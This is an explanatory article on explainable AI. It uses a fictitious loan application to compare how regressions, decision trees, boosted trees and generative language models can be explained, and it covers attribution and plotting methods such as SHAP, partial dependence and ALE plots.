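# Why generative AI models are harder to explain than regressions and decision trees

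## What does it mean to explain a model's output?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that studies how to explain why a model produced a particular output. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) dates interest in such explanations to the expert systems of the 1980s. Researchers built many of the tools now in common use to explain models that predict a number or pick a class, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a card payment is fraudulent. Models that write text and make images came into general use from late 2022, and people want explanations of their outputs too. How well the older tools can explain these outputs depends on what the model computes and on what one accepts as an explanation.

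### One loan application, three models

Suppose a bank is assessing a loan application. The fictitious applicant earns $40,000 a year, spends 35% of her income on existing debts and has missed one payment in the last two years. Banks already use AI in lending. *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. Its title is the name that US federal agencies now use for artificial intelligence. It lists credit decisioning first among the uses of AI.

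The bank could use a regression, boosted trees, or a language model that writes a credit memo. The memo is a page or two of prose that reviews the applicant's finances and ends with a recommendation.

The regression and the boosted trees are traditional models: each has one task, and maps a fixed list of inputs to a number or a class. An input to such a model, income for example, is a feature (policy documents often say "factor"). A small regression for this bank might look like this:

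score = 2.0 + 0.03 × income in thousands − 0.04 × debt share in % − 0.8 × missed payments

The applicant's score is 2.0 + 1.2 − 1.4 − 0.8 = 1.0. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) turns this score into a 73% probability of repayment. The bank lends at 80% or above, so it declines the application.

Boosted trees take the same features and return the same kind of score, but the calculation is longer. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions ("is the debt share above 30%?") that leads to a number. Boosting adds up many small trees, often hundreds, and the training procedure fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Unlike the regression, boosted trees can pick up an interaction, which means that the combined effect of two or more features differs from the sum of their separate effects. A missed payment lowers every applicant's score by 0.8 points in the regression, but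 in the trees it might lower the score by 0.3 points for someone with little debt and 1.5 for someone with a lot.

Although the two models differ in size, both return a single number, and after training they always return the same number for the same applicant.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a generative model, meaning one that produces text, images or other content, usually in many steps and with some randomness. The bank's prompt might be an instruction to write a credit memo, followed by the applicant's file. Software splits this text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up the model's input and output, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models process these lists with an architecture called the transformer. Its central operation, attention, recomputes each token's numbers as a weighted sum over the tokens in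 view, so the numbers for "payment" can reflect the word "missed" just before it.

What comes out at the end of this computation is a probability for every token that could come next. Say the memo has reached the words "The applicant's debt is". The model might give 45% to "high", 30% to "manageable", 10% to "significant", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. A random draw, weighted by these probabilities, picks one. The program appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the following token, and so on until the draw yields a marker that ends the memo. In symbols, the probability of a memo with tokens t₁ to tₙ is a product of conditional probabilities:

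P(memo | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each token thus becomes part of the input for all later ones. If the model draws "manageable", the sentences that follow are more likely to support approval, whereas "high" makes them more likely to support refusal. The same file can therefore produce two memos with opposite recommendations. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), notes that outputs can vary when the input is unchanged, and adds that in extreme cases an unlikely draw can produce a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false. Unlikely draws can't explain every hallucination, however, since a model may also give a high probability to something untrue.

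A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws unlikely tokens. The bank can also skip the draw and always take the most probable token. The memo should then come out much the same each time, but it still results from several hundred choices, each of which depends on the ones before it.

In *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, Schneider (2024) describes how developers first train a language model on very large amounts of general text, typically to predict the next word, then tune it to follow instructions, and often tune it again on human judgements of its answers. Nothing in this procedure is specific to lending. The regression has an input for debt share because someone chose to include it, whereas a loan officer can paste any text into the language model's prompt.

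A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains, using a text prompt to steer the result. Its developers train it by gradually adding noise to real images and fitting the model to reverse the process.

### Two words with no settled meaning

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a person can be told why a model produced an output, and interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand how the model works internally. For the loan, "why did the model recommend refusing this application?" is a question about explainability, and "how did the model get from the file to the refusal?" is one about interpretability. They consider every interpretable model explainable, but not the reverse. They also treat both as matters of degree, so a supervisor may well conclude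 that a model is explainable "to a certain extent".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the words the other way round. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. Broniatowski, in a study NIST published in 2021, illustrates the usage with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic. He also uses the example of a rejected rental application, which applies equally well to the loan. The explanation would be the regression's coefficients, the sum of 1.0 and the cut-off at 80%. The interpretation would be that the applicant has a lot of debt for her income and should reduce it before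 applying again.

Swapping the two terms would not quite turn NIST's definitions into the BIS's, because NIST's "interpretability" includes what the output means for the user's purposes, and the BIS definitions have no separate word for that. NIST is revising the framework that contains its definitions, so its wording may change. A third usage, common among computer scientists, ties interpretability to models simple enough to understand as they stand, such as a linear regression or a small tree, and explainability to the secondary methods that more complex models require. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, describe this as the traditional distinction and report that some authors use the words interchangeably. The BIS usage is the most useful for comparing kinds of model because it allows for the case of the boosted trees, where a bank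 may be able to say why the model refused the applicant although nobody can follow several hundred trees at once.

### What an explanation can cover, and where it comes from

A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. The refused applicant wants a local explanation of what in her file lowered her score. The bank's model validators and its regulator are more interested in global explanations, such as whether the model penalises debt consistently across all applicants. With the regression, one line of arithmetic provides both. The coefficient of −0.04 applies to everyone, and multiplying it by this applicant's value of 35 gives the contribution to her score. Boosted trees need separate local and global explanations, because a missed payment may lower her score much more than another applicant's.

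Some models have built-in explanations. You can explain a small decision tree's output by following its branches, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues put generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, in the same class. Other models require a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. This is often an attribution, which scores each feature by how much it contributed to one output. SHAP and LIME are the best-known attribution methods.

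Attribution requires a choice even in the regression. Calculating how much the applicant's debt share contributed to her score means replacing it with another value, called the baseline, and comparing the two scores. Against a baseline of zero debt, her 35% lowered the score by 1.4 points. Against the average of the bank's past applicants, say 20%, it lowered the score by 0.6 points, which is less than the effect of the missed payment measured against a clean record. Both figures are correct answers to different questions, so a bank that names "the main reason" for the refusal in its letter has chosen a baseline without saying so.

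Two other post hoc approaches are common. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, often only near one input. For example, an analyst might fit a small regression to reproduce the boosted trees' scores for people much like the applicant. A counterfactual explanation states which change to the input would have changed the output. Without the missed payment, the applicant's score would have been 1.8, a probability of 86%, and the bank would have lent. A debt share of 25% would also have been just enough, so one refusal can have several true counterfactuals. Some are more useful to her than others, because she can pay down debt but cannot undo a missed payment.

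### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what determined the output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Schneider lists these as separate requirements, and the loan example shows that an explanation can meet one without the other. Suppose the boosted trees marked the applicant down chiefly for the missed payment, but the bank blamed her debts in its letter. People would believe this false explanation because banks do worry about debt. A printout of all the trees, with every question and number, would be faithful, but people wouldn't find it convincing.

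People can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but checking whether it is faithful requires an experiment on the model or access to its workings. Even then, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. They also warn that a misleading explanation can look plausible. This warning matters more for the memo than for the score, because the memo already gives reasons in good English. As Schneider remarks, explanations in prose are often easier to understand than a table of attributions, and this makes them more plausible but not more faithful.

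### Size or generation?

Many people think that attributions and pictures explain traditional models well and large generative models less well. These two groups of models differ in at least two ways, and either difference could be the reason.

One difference is size. The bank's regression has four numbers, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work by Candelon and others that says people can take in only about seven rules or nodes, and a few hundred boosted trees exceed that limit many times over. Size clearly prevents anyone from reading a model directly. It is less clear that size should prevent an attribution method from working, since the method may need only to change the inputs and measure the change in one number.

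The other is that a generative model's output is itself complex. Schneider, who lists complex models and complex outputs as separate obstacles, compares outputs by how much information they contain. A yes-or-no classifier returns a single bit, so there is one decision to explain. A generated text or image typically contains thousands or even millions of bits, and one can ask about any aspect of it. For the memo, one could ask why it recommends refusal, why it opens with the missed payment, or why its tone is so severe. An attribution needs a single quantity to attribute, so somebody must first choose which quantity to use for the memo. The random draws add another difficulty, since the memo may recommend refusal partly because of how the draws fell.

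A model's size and whether it generates text can be varied roughly independently. If the bank asks a large language model only for the probability of the token "approve", the model is just as large, but it produces one output in one step, with no random draw. The early statistical language models that Atakishiyev and colleagues describe do generate text, predicting each word from the few words before it, yet a small one is little more than a table of word frequencies that anyone can read. If attribution works on the large model with one output, size alone does not make it fail. Generation makes outputs harder to explain even in a small model if people can read the whole table and still can't say why a text came out as it did. The two may also compound each other.

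The OCC, a US bank regulator, applies its existing model risk principles to AI that is neither generative nor agentic (agentic systems take actions as well as produce output). It describes its new framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI of any size. *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), a legal commentary from The Legal 500, adds that the framework scores each use partly on whether a bank can trace an output to a sufficient rationale. The OCC's distinction between kinds of AI is administrative and isn't evidence about which models people can explain.

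Secrecy complicates any such test. Schneider points out that outsiders cannot inspect the internals or training data of the most widely used commercial generative models, which rules out many explanation methods. This obstacle comes from the vendor's restrictions, not from the model's size or the fact that it generates content. A bank that bought a small scoring formula under the same terms would face it too.

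## Why can a regression or a small decision tree be explained with a picture?

A picture of a small regression or decision tree can show everything the model computes. Anyone can use it to work out the output for any input, so a separate explanation would add nothing. This gradually becomes less true as traditional models get larger, and the plots analysts draw for larger models are summaries that leave things out.

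### The regression as a bar chart

Suppose the bank predicts default instead of repayment, using a logistic regression. The weighted sum is now the log-odds of default, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and a higher total means more risk:

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.03 × debt-to-income (%) + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.02 × years employed

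A new applicant has a debt-to-income ratio of 40%, one missed payment and five years in her job. Her log-odds are −2 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.1, which is a default probability of about 47.5%. An applicant with the average value of every feature has log-odds of −2 + 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.2 = −1.1, or about 25%. With the average applicant as the baseline, the gap of 1.0 splits up as follows:

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Coefficient | Contribution to log-odds |
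|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income (%) | 40 | 30 | 0.03 | +0.3 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Years employed | 5 | 10 | −0.02 | +0.1 |

A chart with three bars of these lengths loses no information, because adding their values to −1.1 gives the applicant's score. Each bar also stays the same length whatever the values of the other two features, because the formula contains no interactions.

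This only works for log-odds. Raising the average applicant's missed payments to one before changing anything else adds 12.8 percentage points to the probability of default, while making the same change last adds 14.3 points. So a bank that wants its bars in percentage points, which most people find easier to read, has to choose an order or average the results over several orders.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) cites a technical report in which FICO, the US credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for training its credit models with logistic regression.

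### One path through a tree

A small tree for the same loan might look like this, where each percentage is the default rate among past applicants who gave the same answers:

- No missed payments
  - Debt-to-income of 45% or less: 12%
  - Debt-to-income above 45%: 30%
- At least one missed payment
  - Debt-to-income of 35% or less: 28%
  - Debt-to-income above 35%
    - Three years or more in the job: 46%
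    - Less than three years in the job: 64%

The applicant has missed a payment, her debt is above 35% of her income and she has been in her job for more than three years, so the tree puts her risk at 46%. Those three answers are the whole explanation because the tree used nothing else in her file. The neighbouring branch shows that her risk would have been 28% if her debt had been 35% of her income or less.

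Unlike the regression, this tree has interactions. Time in the job matters only for people with both a missed payment and a lot of debt. The tree is also cruder, because moving from 35% to 36% raises this applicant's risk by 18 points, while moving from 36% to 60% doesn't change it.

### Additive models: one curve per feature

A generalised additive model keeps the regression's sum but replaces each straight line with a curve:

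log-odds of default = constant + f₁(debt-to-income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years employed)

Training finds the shape of each curve from the data. The curve for debt might be flat up to 30% and steep after 40%, which a single coefficient cannot express. To score an applicant, you read the height of each curve at her value and add up the heights, so three small graphs are still the complete model.

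This flexibility can be enough to match the accuracy of much larger models. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) trained an additive model and a set of boosted trees on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Their test accuracies were 0.907 and 0.904, respectively.

The curves show what the model has learned, which may be misleading about the world. Lipton describes a model built by Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk. A doctor can spot such a pattern in a readable model, but still has to know why it is dangerous.

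An additive model leaves out interactions between features. Developers can add a term for two features that matter jointly and draw it as a heat map, but there is no simple way to draw the joint effect of three or four features in two dimensions.

### Plots for models that are too large to read

Analysts can still run a model such as the boosted trees on altered inputs and plot the outputs, commonly in one of three ways.

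A partial dependence plot shows the average output as one feature changes. To find its height at a debt ratio of 40%, the analyst overwrites every past applicant's ratio with 40, leaves the rest of each file alone, runs the model on all the files and averages the results. The same procedure at 10%, 20% and so on produces the curve. In symbols, with n applicants, f for the model and cᵢ for applicant i's other features:

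PD(x) = (1/n) × [f(x, c₁) + f(x, c₂) + … + f(x, cₙ)]

The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* notes that the plot for a linear regression is always a straight line. In the loan example, the line for the log-odds has a slope of 0.03, so the plot only repeats the coefficient.

The average can be misleading for boosted trees. In the earlier example, a missed payment lowered the repayment score by 0.3 points for people with little debt and by 1.5 points for people with a lot. If the bank's applicants divide evenly between the two groups, the partial dependence plot shows a drop of 0.9 points, which is wrong for every applicant.

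*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots to address this problem. The analyst overwrites the feature in the same way but draws a separate curve for each applicant, and here the curves would form two bundles. Averaging the curves gives back the partial dependence plot. With 10,000 applicants the lines overlap too much to read, so in practice analysts plot a sample. An ICE plot also doesn't identify the feature that separates the bundles, so the analyst has to guess that it is debt and colour the lines by debt to check.

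Both plots require running the model on people who could not exist. Suppose the model also uses age. To compute the average at 30 years of employment, the analyst sets employment to 30 years for everyone in the data, including 25-year-olds. The training data contains no such people, so the model's output for them is close to arbitrary, but it is still included in the average. The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot* warns that partial dependence plots cannot be trusted when features are correlated.

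Averaging only over people who really have worked for about 30 years would not solve this. They are also older, so the curve would mix the effect of employment with the effect of age. *Feature Effects*, a course text from LMU Munich, calls this flaw omitted variable bias.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid both problems by measuring small changes. Lecture slides from LMU Munich describe the algorithm. The analyst divides the feature's range into intervals, such as 28 to 32 years of employment. For each applicant in that interval, the analyst runs the model with 32 years and again with 28, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. Age is the same in both runs, so its effect isn't mixed in. Averaging the differences gives the local effect for the interval, and adding up the local effects from left to right gives the curve. Finally, the analyst shifts the curve so that its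 average over all applicants is zero.

ALE plots also take less computation than partial dependence plots. The formulas in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016), which proposed ALE plots, give 20,000 model runs for an ALE plot of one feature for 10,000 applicants, and 500,000 for partial dependence on a grid of 50 values. For two features at once, ALE needs 40,000 runs and partial dependence 25 million.

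These curves still average over people, so opposite effects within an interval cancel out. Each stretch of a curve also comes from different applicants, so the curve doesn't show what 20 more years of work would do for any particular person.

### Where the picture stops being the model

The small regression and the small tree are both what Lipton calls simulatable. In the strict sense, this means a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He leaves "reasonable" open but argues that no class of model qualifies automatically. A regression with enough features, or a deep enough tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

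A bar chart of a regression with 400 features is still exact, but nobody can take in 400 bars, and a chart of the ten longest may leave out most of the prediction. If the other 390 features contribute 0.01 each, they add 3.9 to the log-odds, nearly four times the gap in the loan example.

A reader can often follow a single prediction through a decision tree even when the whole tree is too large to follow. A tree that is 20 questions deep can have over a million end points, but each applicant answers at most 20 questions. Lipton therefore distinguishes the size of a model from the length of the calculation for one prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

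Ensembles such as boosted trees fail on both counts. With 500 trees, even one applicant follows 500 paths, so it makes little difference that each tree is simple. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules, noting that nobody can work out the decision in their head when there are too many of them.

Correlated features can make even a tiny regression hard to interpret. Suppose the bank accidentally enters the debt-to-income ratio twice. Coefficients of 0.03 and 0 give the same predictions as 0.015 and 0.015, or as 0.10 and −0.07. The bar chart would show one bar for debt, two bars half as long, or two large bars pointing in opposite directions. Each chart shows its formula correctly, but a reader would draw a different conclusion from each about how much debt matters.

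Input variables are rarely exact duplicates, but they often partly overlap, which has similar effects. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

### What people do with the pictures

Even an exact picture is useful only if it helps people do something. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants saw the coefficients or only the prediction. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments,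 so the groups differed almost entirely in how the model looked.

The first experiment divided 1,250 people among these four versions and a group without a model. Participants with a model began by guessing what it would predict. Those who saw two features with their coefficients guessed best, as expected of a simulatable model. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

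The last apartment was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The regression priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Surprisingly, participants who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, found the same.

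The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd floor plan. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 participants, it came back except among people who received a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. These results fit the distraction theory fairly well, though none of the experiments measured distraction directly.

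I would not conclude from this that banks should hide their coefficients. The participants were laypeople working with one kind of model on one task. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by using the coefficients to find where the model would go wrong, so transparency did help people who were looking for errors.

Professionals misread plots too. Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted such problems in the census data and watched 11 others explore it. Six had an additive model and its curves, and the other five had boosted trees and SHAP plots, which show how much each feature contributed to a prediction when the model cannot be read directly.

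One planted fault replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. Predicted income then spiked at 38, but only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Three of the 11 noticed that two features both recorded education, the same fault as the bank's duplicated debt ratio. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

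In a later survey of 197 data scientists, only 1.9% could accurately say what the score axis meant on the plots for single features, and nearly half did not understand it at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions. The researchers had shuffled the feature names for some participants so that the least important features appeared at the top. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others but were about as willing to deploy it.

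People with the additive model read their plots more accurately than people with SHAP plots, and found that it took less effort. The two groups saw different models as well as different charts, so the comparison is between two software packages, not just two kinds of chart. It is still modest evidence for using pictures that fully represent the model.

### Should important decisions use only models that people can read?

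Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where a decision can seriously harm someone, organisations should use an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. Her main argument is that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, it could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a person affected by a decision can't tell whether their case is among the 10% it gets wrong. Even full agreement on predictions would not be enough, since a surrogate model may reach the same outputs from different features.

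Rudin thinks readable models are usually not much less accurate than others when the data are tables of meaningful features. If they were, this argument would have limited force. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules was about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors.

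An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.01, a rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to earn its place. Long lists of inputs have a practical cost as well. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Complexity brought no benefit in this example, but the example doesn't cleanly compare an interpretable model with an uninterpretable one, because Rudin herself notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

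Credit scoring provides a closer test. In 2018 FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build and explain a black box that predicts default. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data, and an additive model that she and her colleagues built won one of the prizes. Her reason to expect this elsewhere is that a finite dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. This is a theory, and she doesn't claim to have proved it for any given problem.

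One objection to Rudin's argument is that some tasks have no simple model of equal accuracy. Lipton made a similar point two years before Rudin's paper, warning that requiring transparency could rule out any system able to match people at complex tasks. A hospital that chose a readable model to win its doctors' trust might treat patients less well as a result. Lipton also observed that linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as neural networks, and a coefficient on a feature nobody understands explains very little.

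Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, where a short list of important pixels would make no sense. She proposes building part of the explanation into the network. One design identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical heads, throats and feathers from the training images, then adding up the similarities. She reports that it is about as accurate as the networks it was adapted from. The comparisons determine the output, but no one could calculate the similarities by hand, so the network is interpretable in a weaker sense than the three rules are.

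I find Rudin's case convincing for the loan score, whose inputs are a few columns that already mean something. She suggests that anyone deploying a black box should at least have to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be, and a bank could run that comparison cheaply. The credit memo allows no such comparison, because no known regression or rule list can write one. The bank could, however, let the regression make the lending decision and use the language model only to draft the text.

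## How do SHAP and LIME attribute a prediction to its inputs?

The regression's bar chart divides the gap between an applicant's score and the average score into one contribution per feature. SHAP and LIME produce the same kind of chart for models that people can't interpret directly. Both methods compare the model's outputs on altered versions of the applicant's file, so they can work on any model that returns a number. They differ in how they calculate contributions from those outputs.

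### Dividing a prediction among features

Dividing a prediction among its features is difficult mainly because features interact. Suppose a model predicts an 80% risk of default for applicants who have high debt and have missed a payment, and 20% for everyone else. Half of all applicants have high debt, half have missed a payment, and the two are independent, so a quarter have both. The average prediction is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%. The prediction for an applicant with both problems is 45 percentage points higher. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from her debt, because the predicted risk rises only when both problems are present.

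In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players whose value depends on who else is playing. Several researchers had already applied the rule to predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The method reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how the expected prediction changes:

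| Known about the applicant | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 |
| High debt | 0.5 |
| Missed payment | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.8 |

If debt comes first, it adds 0.15 and the missed payment adds the remaining 0.30. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 0.15 and debt adds 0.30. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.225, and together they account for the 0.45.

With n features, the contribution of feature i is

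φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. If the model has two features, this share is always one half.

These contributions describe how a prediction differs from the average, but readers can easily mistake them for advice on how to change it. For an applicant with high debt and a clean payment record, the model predicts a 20% risk, and the same calculation gives −0.225 for the clean record and +0.075 for the debt. Paying off the debt would not lower her predicted risk, because the model gives 20% to everyone with a clean record. Her debt gets a positive contribution because the average includes people who have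 missed payments, whose predicted risk does depend on debt.

### Why use Shapley's rule?

Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that consist of a base value plus one contribution per feature, and they ask for three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the contributions add up to the model's output. In the example, 0.35 + 0.225 + 0.225 = 0.8.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets a contribution of zero.
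- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination of the other features, its contribution does not fall.

They prove, building on results in game theory, that Shapley's rule is the only one with all three.

Consistency is the least obvious of these, and an older heuristic for trees, the Saabas method, shows what can go wrong without it. The heuristic follows the applicant's path through the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature tested at that step. If the tree in the example tests missed payments first, the missed payment gets 0.15 and the debt 0.30. Reversing the order of the tests swaps these figures, although every applicant still gets the same prediction. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the heuristic's use of a single ordering. They show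 that it can give a feature less credit when the model changes so that the feature clearly matters more.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people would divide credit the same way. They described a sickness score to 30 people recruited online: 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both, and 0 for neither. When both symptoms are present, Shapley's rule gives each one 1 of the 2 points, measured from the score of 0 for neither. Another 52 people divided a $5 prize among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly, where the prize depended only on the best score. The rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing. The most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. This is some evidence that the rule is plausible, at least for very simple models, but it can't show whether the contributions are faithful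 to a model that people don't understand.

### What does "absent" mean?

The proof that only one rule will do takes the values v(S) as given. But most models cannot run with blanks in the file, so something has to stand in for the unknown features. There are three common choices, where x is the applicant's file and f is the model:

- **A single reference** fills the gaps with the values of one chosen applicant r: v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest).
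- **A marginal baseline** fills them with the values of many past applicants in turn and averages the outputs: v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z_rest)], where Z is a randomly chosen past applicant.
- **A conditional baseline** averages only over applicants who share the known values: v(S) = E[f(Z) | Z_S = x_S].

The choice of comparison can greatly change the attributions. If we compare the applicant, who has high debt and a missed payment, with someone who has neither, each problem gets 0.3. If we compare her with someone who has high debt but no missed payment, her missed payment gets 0.6 and her debt gets 0.

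*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that marginal and conditional baselines agree only when the features are independent, as they are in the example. It argues that every attribution depends on such assumptions, and that anyone who publishes an attribution should state them.

Conditional and marginal baselines can give different attributions for the same prediction. Suppose a model returns 1 for high debt and 0 for low debt, and ignores the applicant's credit card balance, which is also in the data. Half the applicants have high debt, and the same people have high balances. With a conditional baseline, learning that an applicant's balance is high raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because everyone with a high balance also has high debt. Debt and balance therefore get 0.25 each. With a marginal baseline, debt gets 0.5 and balance gets zero.

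*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an abstract version of this example to argue for marginal baselines. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is conceptually right and the definition is wrong, because an attribution should describe how the output changes when someone changes the model's inputs. How debts and card balances are related in the world doesn't matter for that purpose. They wrote the paper partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectations.

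However, marginal baselines, like partial dependence plots, run the model on applicants who could not exist. Conditional baselines avoid this, but the analyst must estimate how the features depend on each other.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another option, using causal links between the features. Suppose missed payments lead to fees that increase debt. Adding a missed payment would then raise the applicant's expected debt, but increasing her debt would not change her expected number of missed payments. The analyst has to supply these links, and a bank may not know them.

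There is a strong case for using marginal baselines to show which inputs a model used, because a refusal letter that blamed a card balance the model ignored would be false. A conditional baseline suits other questions, such as whether scores follow a characteristic that isn't a direct input to the model. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two best-known SHAP algorithms, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, typically compute marginal values, which it calls "interventional".

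### SHAP on the regression

In the regression, revealing a feature changes the expected log-odds by the same amount whatever else is known. The average over orderings is therefore that same amount:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient. The bar chart's contributions of 0.3 for debt, 0.6 for the missed payment and 0.1 for time in the job came from the same calculation, so with independent features SHAP returns exactly those three bars. The base value is the average log-odds of −1.1. (Lundberg and Lee print the intercept as the base value in their formula for linear models. That must be a slip, because −2 + 1.0 would give −1.0 and the applicant's log-odds are −0.1.)

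If the features are correlated, a marginal baseline still gives these bars, but a conditional one may not.

When the bars are shown in percentage points, a feature's effect depends on the order in which features are added. SHAP also solves this problem, by averaging each feature's effect over all six orders. With the average applicant as the single reference, this gives 13.6 points for the missed payment, 6.7 for debt and 2.2 for time in the job. These add up to the 22.5 points between her 47.5% and the average applicant's 25%.

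### KernelSHAP: estimating the values for any model

The formula requires v(S) for every set of features, called a coalition, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. Three features form eight coalitions, and 30 form over a billion. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the contributions from a sample of coalitions.

The algorithm picks a coalition, such as debt and time in the job, and keeps the applicant's values for those features. It fills in the rest from a background set of past applicants, runs the model on each completed file and averages the outputs. After doing this for many coalitions, it fits a linear regression that predicts the averages from which features were present. The coefficients are the SHAP values, provided that each coalition has the weight

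(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014, which is 70 times less. The smallest and largest coalitions count most because they show what a feature does almost alone, or when nearly everything else is known.

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty coalition and the full one, so the regression must match both exactly. In the two-feature example, it must equal 0.35 for the empty coalition and 0.8 for the full one, so the contributions must sum to 0.45. The two single-feature coalitions both have a value of 0.5 and equal weights, so the best fit gives each feature 0.225, as before.

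According to *RelShap* (2026), the published code uses every coalition when there are few features and draws coalitions at random only when using them all becomes infeasible. If it draws the same coalition twice, it increases that coalition's weight instead of adding another row to the regression. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that the estimates converge to the true values as the sample approaches all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features, but that practical samples are often orders of magnitude smaller. With 30 features, a sample of 5,000 covers about one coalition in 200,000.

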